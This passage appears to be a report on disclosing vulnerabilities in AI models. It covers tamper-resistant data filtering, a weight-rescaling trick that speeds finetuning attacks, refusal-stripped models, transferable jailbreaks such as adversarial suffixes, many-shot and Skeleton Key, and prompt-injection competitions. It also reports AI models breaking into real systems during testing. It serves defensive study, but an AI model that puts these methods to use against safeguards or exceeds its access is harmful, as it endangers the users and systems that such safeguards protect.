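The researchers then attacked the filtered models by finetuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Ordinary finetuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it didn't restore the knowledge that had been filtered out.

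Filtering can fail even without finetuning. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it, so a model with a search tool might look up what it never learned. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, closed this gap. But none of the defences worked against finetuning combined with a supplied passage.

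Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or obedience can arise without any particular document. Hacking skills would probably be hard to filter out for a related reason. As the dispute over Fable 5 showed, a model that can repair code can also find its weaknesses, and developers won't remove programming from the training data.

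### Does filtering last?

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a ten-thousand-step attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs roughly $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text to train on.

Getting good data may be the real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands, but argued that good data would be harder to get than computing power. They used relatively harmless material that, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to produce. A truly dangerous collection would probably need rarer expertise. Nobody has yet measured how good the data has to be.

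Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where the data to remove is easy to find. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and developers often publish their weights. The team trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering worked better as the models grew. When the task was to predict the effects of mutations, scaling up a filtered model brought only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins but 99% for other proteins.

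They then finetuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed, which restored nearly all the lost performance. Larger models cost more to finetune, but even the largest cost no more than about $80 and needed at most about 0.4% as much data as its original training. When the missing data is public, as it was here, filtering delays access to that performance by only a few hours.

Filtering training data still works better than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared the two on medical knowledge in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The most precise kind of filtering removes individual tokens. In the largest model, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo this filtering as to undo unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much to undo the filtering of whole documents.

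Larger models needed proportionally less retraining to recover in the medical experiments but proportionally more in the protein experiments, so extrapolating from either study to a model hundreds of times larger is risky.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, raise a more basic doubt about counting steps. A language model works out which earlier words are relevant to the current one by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Someone can make all the queries 8 times larger and all the keys 8 times smaller without changing the model's answers:

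(8 × query) × (key ÷ 8) = query × key

However, rescaling changes how the model responds to training. For example, 6 × 4 and 48 × 0.5 both equal 24, but adding 0.1 to the second factor in each raises the first product by 0.6 and the second by 4.8. An attacker can therefore make a model learn faster by rescaling it, which takes a single pass through part of the file and no extra data.

The team tried this on the original filtered and unfiltered models, finetuning each for 293 steps on part of a biology test. The table gives results over three runs.

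| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score on the training questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model, which was trained on all the dangerous material, look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

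Their own results don't quite support that. On new questions, which better test what a model has learned, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. With three runs, this gap could be chance, but it could also be the filter's real contribution. The experiment also stopped at 293 steps, so it shows little about the rest of the 10,000.

Their mathematical argument is stronger. They construct a simple model that contains no information about the dangerous subject and still learns it in one step. A developer therefore cannot promise that a model will resist tampering just because its training data was clean. The developer would also have to show that no easy change to the weights speeds up the attack.

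### What can a developer do after release?

Several measures remain once the weights are public. Most of them help an honest operator and do almost nothing about a dishonest one.

| Measure | An outsider attacks the operator | The operator misuses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected version | Protects operators who switch | The old file still works |
| Small add-on to the weights | Easier to install than a whole new model | The operator leaves it out |
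| Warning on the model's page | Helps operators who see it, but also informs attackers | No protection, and may advertise the flaw |
| Removal from a download site | Stops some new operators from installing the flawed version | Existing copies remain, though newcomers have to look harder |
| Filter run by the operator | Can block known attacks without new weights | The operator switches it off |

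Circuit breaking, for example, is an add-on that uses small sets of extra numbers alongside the original weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary finetuning soon made it ineffective. An operator who installs such a repair and then trains the model on company documents may lose the protection, so the operator should install the repair last and test it again after every change.

Filters are often the most practical option for a deployer facing prompt injection, because they don't depend on the developer and can keep working when the deployer replaces the model. The deployer can also remove the model's access to private data or its ability to send messages, as Willison's analysis of EchoLeak suggests.

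Removal depends on the sites that host models. In July 2026, the largest, Hugging Face, held more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) gave a figure of about 7,000 for November 2025. The two counts may use different labels, but there is no sign that the site has cleared out such models.

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Another version by the same person, also without safeguards, remained available to users who accepted certain conditions. The company didn't explain why it treated the two differently. One possible reason is that its rules concern what a model is designed for, and removing refusals has uses other than hacking.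 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says it simply turns a model into "an answering machine".

Taking down models stripped of their safeguards won't stop determined criminals, who can strip a model themselves. Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, distinguishes between criminals doing this themselves and someone offering finished models to everyone. The distinction seems right, because many people who would download a ready-made model wouldn't know how to produce one, and a takedown at least delays them.

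### Can outsiders make the repairs?

Supporters of open weights reply that publication also lets far more people find and fix flaws. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that all models carry their trainers' assumptions and biases, which others can inspect and revise when the weights are open. The company, which publishes open models itself, also says in the article that release is irreversible and that the risks of misuse are real.

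The research on filtering shows a benefit of releasing weights. Because O'Brien's team published its models, Rosati's team could test them directly and found a weakness in the original measurements. With a hosted model, Rosati's team would have needed the company's permission and access to its weights. An operator of an open model can also keep the exact version a finder tested, reproduce the flaw and check a repair.

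Outsiders can also act when the developer has lost interest or gone out of business. A hospital that finds a dangerous error in an open model can retrain its own copy and share the result with other hospitals. Users of a hosted model would have to wait for the company to fix the error.

This argument is strong for errors, bias and prompt injection, where operators want the flaw fixed. It is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because anyone who can revise a model can also remove its safeguards. The two sides often have different flaws in mind, and a policy that suits one kind of flaw can be wrong for another.

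### What does private notice still achieve?

Finders can help most before the weights are public, when the developer can still retrain the model or decide against releasing it. Thinking Machines Lab gave four outside organisations early access to its model Inkling, and ran its own finetuning study to test what the model could do in the worst case. It released the weights after concluding that they were unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open models. Comparing a model with those already released is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the moving baseline in Anthropic's severity scale, because each release makes the next look less dangerous.

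The company also favours releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access through its own service. If someone reports a flaw at that stage, the company can fix it for every user. After the weights are published, a report can still help the developer fix the next version and any copy it hosts itself. It can also give honest operators time to prepare, but more people may install the flawed version during a long wait before disclosure.

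If a flaw mainly helps operators misuse the model, a disclosure window achieves very little, because they won't install the repair however long the finder waits. The finder should still tell the developer, but the main decision is how much detail to publish. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, can withhold dangerous details under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, "especially for open weight models" and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.

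Dangerous training material may be more worth withholding than the attack method. General methods for removing refusals have been public for years, so announcing that they work on one more model reveals little. A good collection of dangerous training material is much harder to obtain, and someone who had one could spend less than $100 to undo the effects of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Private notice is more useful if an attack developed on open weights also works on hosted models, because the companies hosting them can still block it.

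## Who must be told when one attack works on many models?

An attack developed on one company's model often works on other companies' models too, and researchers call such an attack transferable. A universal jailbreak, by contrast, may work on only one model. Someone who finds a transferable attack may have dozens of developers to tell. Many of them are competitors, and some can't repair the copies of their models that people are running.

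### The 2023 suffix attack

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used freely available models to attack commercial models whose weights they had never seen. Their program searched for a string of text, often close to gibberish, that would make a model agree to a harmful request when added to the end of the request. The search needed a model's weights to work out which changes to the string would help, so the team ran it on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models. They then tried the strings on other models, including the commercial ones.

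The table shows the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each commercial model answered.

| Model | Request alone | With one string | With up to four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The scoring in the last column favors the attacker, because the team counted a request as a success if any of the strings worked. For PaLM-2, the team also checked eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

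Zou and colleagues warned against making too much of Claude 2's large apparent safety advantage over GPT-3.5. They had developed the attack strings on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so was in effect a copy of GPT-3.5. Strings developed on a copy of Claude might have worked better on Claude.

Before publishing, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected their printed examples to stop working, but thought it was unclear how anyone could deal with the underlying problem. They published the method anyway because they thought any dedicated team would eventually find it. The recipients they listed did not include the developers of some smaller open models, such as Falcon, that the attack had also broken.

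### Why attacks transfer

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models probably process a given sentence in similar ways. They also teach refusals by similar methods, so if one company's safety training missed a phrasing, the others' may well have missed it too. Some products share a component. After OpenAI blocked the repeated-word attack in ChatGPT, the attack still affected the same model through Microsoft's cloud service.

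In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether similar processing affects how well jailbreaks transfer between models. They gave each of 20 open models 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests. They collected ten answers to every prompt because a single answer could be a fluke.

They measured similarity separately, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly in its internal calculations, known as its neighbours. They then compared the neighbours in two models:

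similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in at least one

If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, they would share 50 of 150 links, giving a similarity of one third.

In very similar pairs of models, a jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted well whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs shared jailbreaks too, so similarity doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer. The researchers then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two became more similar, and jailbreaks developed on the imitation worked better on the original. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

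The imitation experiment also suggests that keeping weights secret gives only limited protection, because anyone with an account can collect a hosted model's ordinary answers. An attacker may not even need to collect them, since, as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out, people can develop a universal attack on a powerful open model and use the same text on larger closed ones.

### How often do attacks transfer now?

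Angell and colleagues also describe transfer as highly inconsistent, especially against models with a lot of safety training. Later results are mixed, partly because researchers count different things.

In 2025 tests on AI agents, attacks designed for one model often worked on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tried attacks from a large public competition on models other than their original targets. So many worked that the paper warns of correlated failures, in which different companies' systems break in the same way. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections on agents that browse the web. When an injection hijacked GPT-5 on a task, other models failed on the same task 82.5% of the time on average. For injections that hijacked DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the figure was 39.1%.

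Weaker models fail more often whatever the attack, which explains part of that gap. Even so, a finder who breaks the most resistant model should assume that weaker ones are vulnerable too. Breaking a weak model is much less evidence that stronger ones are vulnerable.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on several families of models. Entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so these results may overstate how well an unchanged attack transfers.

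*APort Vault* (2026) found less transfer when it replayed 2,809 unchanged attacks against 14 models acting as payment agents. Excluding tests in which the agent's own instructions told it to comply, 83 attacks caused at least one model to make a payment it should not have made. Of these, 43 worked on only one model, and the other 40, nearly half, worked on two to five.

Leading developers' models now seem to differ in how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks. In August, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Search guided by experts found roughly ten times as many as random search in Grok and Gemini, but still found none in the other two models.

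Attacks can also carry over to a developer's next model. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, Mozilla's reporting programme tried its stock of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. It found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the government's order cut the tests short.

A general attack technique seems to transfer between models more readily than a particular piece of text, so a finder can't tell from one success who else needs to know. Testing every model would show this, but it would usually break every company's terms of service.

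### Who passes on the warning?

The simplest arrangement is for the finder to write to each company. When Ahmed's team extracted books from four companies' models, it notified all four on the same day and gave each 90 days. Few finders are as well organised. Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers had several times asked them where to report flaws affecting more than one developer. These flaws often needed to be reported to several systems. FLARE-AI can send all the reports at once, but a company the finder overlooks may still not be told.

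Developers sometimes warn their competitors before publishing an attack that works on many models. Anthropic did this before releasing *Many-shot jailbreaking* (April 2024), which described an attack that fills a very long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. The attack worked on Anthropic's models and on other companies'. Training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples the attack needed. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

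Anthropic said it wanted a culture in which developers share such attacks openly. It also thought others would probably discover this one soon, because researchers had already studied shorter versions.

Microsoft did something similar that year with a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, which persuades a model to answer forbidden requests with a warning instead of refusing. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that the jailbreak worked on seven models from six companies in April and May 2024. GPT-4 mostly resisted it. Microsoft told the affected developers before publishing, though it had also briefly covered the technique under another name in a conference talk. It also shared its findings about another jailbreak, Crescendo, so that other developers could check whether they were affected.

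A large developer is in some ways well placed to warn others, since it knows whom to contact and its competitors are likely to read what it sends. But it can also fix its own products before telling anyone, and it chooses who gets the warning. Neither company stated in its post when it told the others, so outsiders can't judge whether the notice was long enough.

A trade body could make this sharing routine. In 2025 Frontier Model Forum members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, so they don't have to negotiate terms each time. But finders outside the member companies can't see what the members exchange or how quickly they act on it. An agreement among leading developers also does little to help a start-up that has finetuned an open model.

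Dziemian and colleagues, who organised the 2026 prompt injection competition, gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. They gave the British and American government testing institutes all the attacks, and publicly released 95 that had worked on Qwen, a family of open models, but on no closed model. This compromise between openness and commercial secrecy probably made it easier for rival developers to take part. However, a developer doesn't automatically see an attack that broke a rival's closed model, even if the attack would also work on its own model.

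A neutral coordinator can contact all the companies itself. David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked on many services with almost the same wording. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven affected by Liddle's. It describes the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but more worrying because they worked on so many services.

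The coordinator published its note on April 25, 2025. It had notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI 50 days earlier, but Meta only 38 days earlier and X only 17. Microsoft's Copilot was on both lists of affected services, but the note has no record of Microsoft being notified.

The CERT Coordination Center said that various developers had provided statements and changed their services, but its record contains only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek said the report described a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The record marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although it also lists DeepSeek among the affected services. It marks every other company as "Unknown". A business choosing between these services could learn that a problem had existed, but not which companies had fixed it.

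| Messenger | Who chooses the recipients? | Who sets the publication date? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | The finder | The finder, unless an agreement forbids it | Some companies may not reply, and the finder may miss others |
| Developer | A competitor of the recipients | Usually the same competitor | It can protect its own products first |
| Trade body | The members | The members | Non-members may hear last |
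| Coordinator | The coordinator, using the finder's evidence | The coordinator, after consulting the parties | It can't make a company answer or repair anything |

A coordinator seems the best choice for a finder without contacts, and a direct warning from one developer to another is probably fastest. Someone who finds a serious attack could use both.

### Pliny's claim

On July 24, 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak that worked on all the leading models, and said the details would stay private for a disclosure period. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had disputed Pliny's June claim to have broken Fable 5.

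Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the July claim. The August tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the models Pliny had named, but this doesn't refute the claim. The testers searched without Pliny's method, and a developer that had received it might have blocked it by then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that a recent universal jailbreak had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the claim was at least plausible for that model.

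Announcing that a jailbreak exists while withholding the method resembles Project Zero's practice of naming a product a week after reporting a flaw in it, but Project Zero has a public log where readers can later check what happened. When the jailbreak supposedly works on every model, all users get a warning they can't act on, and attackers learn that such a method may be worth looking for. A coordinator could reduce the confusion by testing the method privately and publishing only which models it worked on.

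### Four announcements of one problem

A case from the same summer, involving incidents during testing rather than a jailbreak, shows what happens when companies publish separately. In late July 2026, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into real systems during its tests in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how the four then disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last.

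For much of that time, the public heard about what looked like unrelated failures at different companies. Journalists connected three of them to Irregular in August, and in September the company confirmed that all four were part of the same issue. As Constantin argues, four developers independently losing control of their models would mean something quite different from one problem at a shared supplier.

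A joint statement in late July or August could have prevented that misunderstanding. Agreeing on one might have taken longer, since each company presumably had its own investigation to finish, but Irregular knew about all four cases from the start and could have proposed a common date. The delay did not give attackers a technique to copy, as it might with a jailbreak. If the first of four companies explains a transferable attack before the other three have blocked it, users of those three companies' models are exposed.

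### Why more recipients make it harder

Three of the six events in CERT/CC's model, described earlier, happen separately for each developer: learning of the flaw, preparing a fix and deploying it. But the public learns of the flaw only once, and there is only one first published exploit and one first observed attack. One developer's announcement can therefore end the disclosure window for all of them.

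Developers also work at different speeds. Suppose four of them need 5, 20, 45 and 90 days to block an attack. Waiting for the slowest means keeping the attack secret for 85 days after the fastest has finished, and somebody else may find it in the meantime. Publishing on day 45 shortens the secrecy but leaves the slowest company's users exposed to a publicly known attack for another 45 days. A slow company therefore has a strong reason to ask for more time, while a fast one may want credit for its fix.

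Developers of open-weight models can't fix a vulnerability quietly, because they have to tell their users to install a corrected version, and attackers can read the same message. To keep the attack secret, a finder might wait until publication day to tell these developers, but then the honest operators of their models get no time to prepare. A finder may also miss small developers by accident, since many AI vendors have no disclosure channel.

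Competition also makes companies warier. A developer that receives a report early could try the attack on its rivals' products and tell customers that its own is safer. Even if nobody does this, fear of it could make companies reluctant to admit that an attack works on their models, and the others would then know less about how many models it affects.

Every extra recipient also increases the chance of a leak. If each recipient keeps the secret with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the probability that all *n* of them keep it is

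*p*ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that a given recipient doesn't leak, is 0.98, which would be a good record. With 5 recipients, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. With 50, it falls to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so a leak is more likely than not. To get back to 0.90 with 50 recipients, *p* would have to be about 0.998.

The 98% is only an illustration, and real recipients differ. Hundreds of people may be able to read a report at a large company, but only two at a small one. The risk of a leak also depends on how long recipients have to stay quiet, so a finder can reduce it by telling companies in stages. Those with the most users and the slowest repairs would hear first, and the rest would get a few days' notice. The curl project does something like this when it alerts Linux distributions about a week before a release. For a jailbreak, the finder could also send the later group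 a description of the technique or a ready-made classifier instead of the working prompts.

### Vultron

CERT/CC designed Vultron, a protocol for disclosures involving many parties, to track who has agreed to what, and published the first full version in 2022. Vultron defines a set of messages that the parties' systems can exchange and three records that those messages update. It doesn't determine when to publish or how bad a flaw is.

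One record tracks whether each party has received the report, considers it valid, and has accepted or postponed the work. Another tracks the embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a certain date. Any party can propose an embargo or a change to one, and the others accept or reject it. The last record tracks the six events, with separate entries for each developer's progress on a fix and shared entries for what the public and attackers know.

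If a finder proposes a 45-day embargo and one developer wants 90 days, Vultron's guidance is to accept the 45 days first and treat the 90 as a proposed extension, so that an agreement is in place while they negotiate. Parties who join later must accept the embargo before they see the details. The embargo ends for everyone if the flaw becomes public or attacks begin.

In the cases above, a shared record would have made X's later notification obvious to everyone handling the two systemic jailbreaks. DeepSeek could have recorded that it considered the report invalid without leaving the other companies' status unclear. Irregular could have used an embargo to propose a single date for the four announcements.

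Vultron depends on voluntary cooperation, however, and can't punish a party that leaks or ignores its messages. It also relies on the six-event model, which fits partial repairs poorly, and an open-weight developer can't know when a fix has been fully deployed.

The parties also have to know whom to invite. In ordinary software, a flaw in a shared library affects the products that contain that library, and many vendors keep lists of the components they use. No such list exists for transferable attacks, because two models can share a weakness without sharing any code. Someone has to try the attack on each model, and a coordinator with the developers' permission could do that more safely than a finder working alone.

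## When should an attack on a model be published?

A protocol like Vultron can record a publication date, but people have to choose it. Researchers who attack AI models come from two fields with different publishing habits. Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint online before peer review, often with the code. Other teams can then repeat the experiment, and whoever posts first gets the credit. Security researchers normally tell the vendor and wait for a fix before publishing.

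### What researchers do now

Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* that telling the vendor is "effectively, a requirement" for a security paper that reports a vulnerability. They compared 23 such papers with 19 on privacy violations, and only 4 of the privacy papers reported notifying anyone. The sample is small, but the difference matters for data extraction, which is as much a privacy problem as a security one.

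Some rules in machine learning encourage openness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors to JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests, are expected to release their material. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends something closer to security practice, in which researchers contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and say in the paper that they did so. For models with open weights, it recommends that researchers at least try to alert the developer or the site that hosts the model.

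*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers about language models that carry out cyberattacks. Half of them released code or prompts, with a higher share among preprints (68%) than among peer-reviewed papers (40%). But all the papers that reported a coordinated disclosure were also preprints, so researchers who post early are not always careless. Three teams had contacted a model's provider about its dangerous abilities. These papers studied models as attackers rather than as targets, so the figures are only a rough guide to jailbreak research.

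Some researchers don't notify developers of their attacks because they think the attacks aren't new. *ADVERSA* (2026) jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for instance by presenting requests as academic work, and notified none of the companies because this kind of trick was already well known. *REPRO* (2026), which describes a program that evolves attack prompts automatically, gives a similar reason. Its team offers the prompts to any affected developer that asks, and plans to notify developers before submitting future papers that contain new kinds of attack.

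This reasoning is sound for the general technique but weaker for the specific prompts. A developer that already knows about academic framing could still use new examples to train a classifier, but it can't ask for them until it hears about the paper.

### What waiting can achieve

Whisper Leak is an attack that lets someone watching encrypted internet traffic guess the topic of a person's conversation with a chatbot. The researchers who found it notified 28 providers in June 2025 and held back their paper until November. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

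Users of four large companies therefore had some protection before the attack became public. A 90-day window would have ended before Microsoft's fix. But by November, waiting longer would probably have done little for customers of the companies that had refused or ignored the report.

*XOXO* (2025) describes how an attacker could mislead GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. The researchers reported the attack to GitHub, and later tests suggested that GitHub had blocked that specific attack. They published anyway, partly because the weakness affected several companies' models and other researchers can't design defences against a mechanism they don't know about.

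A long delay before publication is harder to justify when the company has no working channel for reports. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) is about jailbreaks that hide a request in a cipher. The research team reported them on May 20, 2026. OpenAI replied within days. Google did not answer two reports sent through Gemini's reporting tool. To reach Anthropic, the team resorted to emailing safety researchers at addresses listed on the company's papers. The team is holding back its findings for now to give all three companies time, although it is unclear whether anyone at Google has read the reports.

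### Reasons to publish sooner

Delaying publication until there is a fix makes sense only if one is coming. There may be no fix for a model whose weights have been released. A fix may also be easy to bypass. Nasr's team waited 90 days for a filter that Dropbox soon bypassed.

Someone else may find the same attack. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that AI tools have made this more common for bugs in ordinary software. Rediscovery is probably common for jailbreaks too, because they need no special equipment. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) uses this argument to justify publishing a method for identifying people in a set of interviews released by Anthropic. It argues that motivated attackers could work out the method with widely available AI agents, and might already have done so. The author reported the problem to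 Anthropic and left the prompts and procedure out of the paper.

Those interviews also show why users may have a right to know. Someone who spoke on the understanding that readers wouldn't recognise them has a reason to know that the anonymity was weak, even if nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded. A business choosing an AI agent has a similar reason to know that one product is much easier to hijack than another.

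Publication can also pressure a developer that plays down a report, although better evidence sometimes works too. In May 2026, a finder named Green disclosed a weakness in how several companies protected their models' reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Green said that the companies had not acknowledged any security implications. A second team then showed that it could recover secrets from traces in public datasets. After it privately sent the companies full details, they acknowledged the report and the attacks stopped working. Green's earlier disclosure may have helped, so it is unclear how much the new evidence achieved alone.

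### Does publicity make vendors work faster?

The best evidence on whether disclosure pressures vendors to fix flaws comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made vendors that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Raising a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1% to 2.5%, for example, would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

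Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT had not disclosed. The second finding suggests that response speed depends on who discloses a vulnerability, as well as on whether it is made public.

Shape of Code (2016) replotted the data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and the simple curve seems to show the opposite, that vendors fixed privately reported flaws faster. The two results may be compatible, because a plot that doesn't adjust for severity will show this pattern if finders tend to keep the worst flaws private and vendors fix the worst flaws first. Still, a result that depends on such adjustments deserves some caution.

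A more basic reason it may not carry over to AI models is that publicity can make a company assign more engineers to a bug they know how to fix, but it can't give them a solution to prompt injection. Arora and colleagues measured the time until a vendor released a patch, which is a clear event. With AI models, publicity might even encourage quick, partial filters, which a study like theirs could count as patches. Fixes are also easier to deliver for hosted models, so a willing company may need less pressure than a software vendor did in 2002.

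### A simple model of the harm

Suppose an attack causes 1 unit of harm a day while it is private, because a few people may know about it, and 10 units a day once it is public and unfixed. A fix ends the harm. If the developer needs 30 days to fix the model, publishing at once causes 30 × 10 = 300 units of harm, while waiting for the fix causes 30 × 1 = 30.

Now suppose there is no fix. Over a year, publishing at once costs 365 × 10 = 3,650 units. A 60-day wait costs

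(60 × 1) + (305 × 10) = 3,110

Waiting prevents only 15% of the harm, and nearly all the rest comes after the window closes. The last two rows of the table each change one assumption, and either change makes early publication better.

| Situation | Publish at once | Wait up to 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| The fix arrives on day 30 either way | 300 | 30 |
| No fix arrives within a year | 3,650 | 3,110 |
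| The developer ignores private reports but fixes the flaw 10 days after publication | 100 | 160 |
| No fix arrives, but users who know about the flaw can avoid it, so public harm is only 0.5 a day | 182.5 | 212.5 |

In the third row, the finder's 60-day wait has no benefit, and the ten dangerous days still occur. The fourth row describes a flaw that is more useful to customers than to attackers once known, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to people in distress.

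The speed-up in repairs that Arora and colleagues found would not justify immediate publication here. If publicity cut the average repair time from 100 days to 40 but raised the daily harm from 1 unit to 10, total harm would rise from 100 units to 400. Immediate publication would reduce total harm only if it multiplied the daily harm by less than 2.5.

Rediscovery is also a weaker argument for immediate publication than its supporters suggest. If another person publishes the unfixable attack on day 10, the finder's wait still saves 90 units, compared with 540 for a full 60-day wait. Rediscovery is a good reason to shorten the window, but it justifies publishing immediately only if attackers are already using the flaw so widely that publication would add little harm.

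These numbers are invented, and the tenfold jump after publication largely determines the results. Permanent silence looks best for the unfixable attack, with only 365 units of harm, because the model leaves out defences that other researchers might develop and safer choices by future customers. It also assumes that a finder must publish everything or nothing. If a general description without working prompts raised the harm to only 2 units a day, publishing it at once would lead to 730 units of harm over the year, much less than publishing everything after 60 days.

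### Transluce's policy

Transluce, the non-profit evaluator, adopted a policy in August 2026 that treats two kinds of flaw differently. It defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that meets three conditions:

- People widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable.
- Malicious users could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
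- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer before the public about most conventional security bugs and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days to publish, though it can agree to a longer wait if the developer is making a good-faith effort. If the vulnerability may affect other companies' models, Transluce may tell those companies too.

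Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception, hate speech and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. A flaw like the one in the table's last row could therefore be published without advance notice.

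Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but they fit the definition badly because some may have no feasible fix beyond blocking the reported prompts. A strict reading of the third condition would put the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix in the category with no promise of advance notice. Transluce presumably doesn't intend this, and could avoid it by counting a partial repair as a fix.

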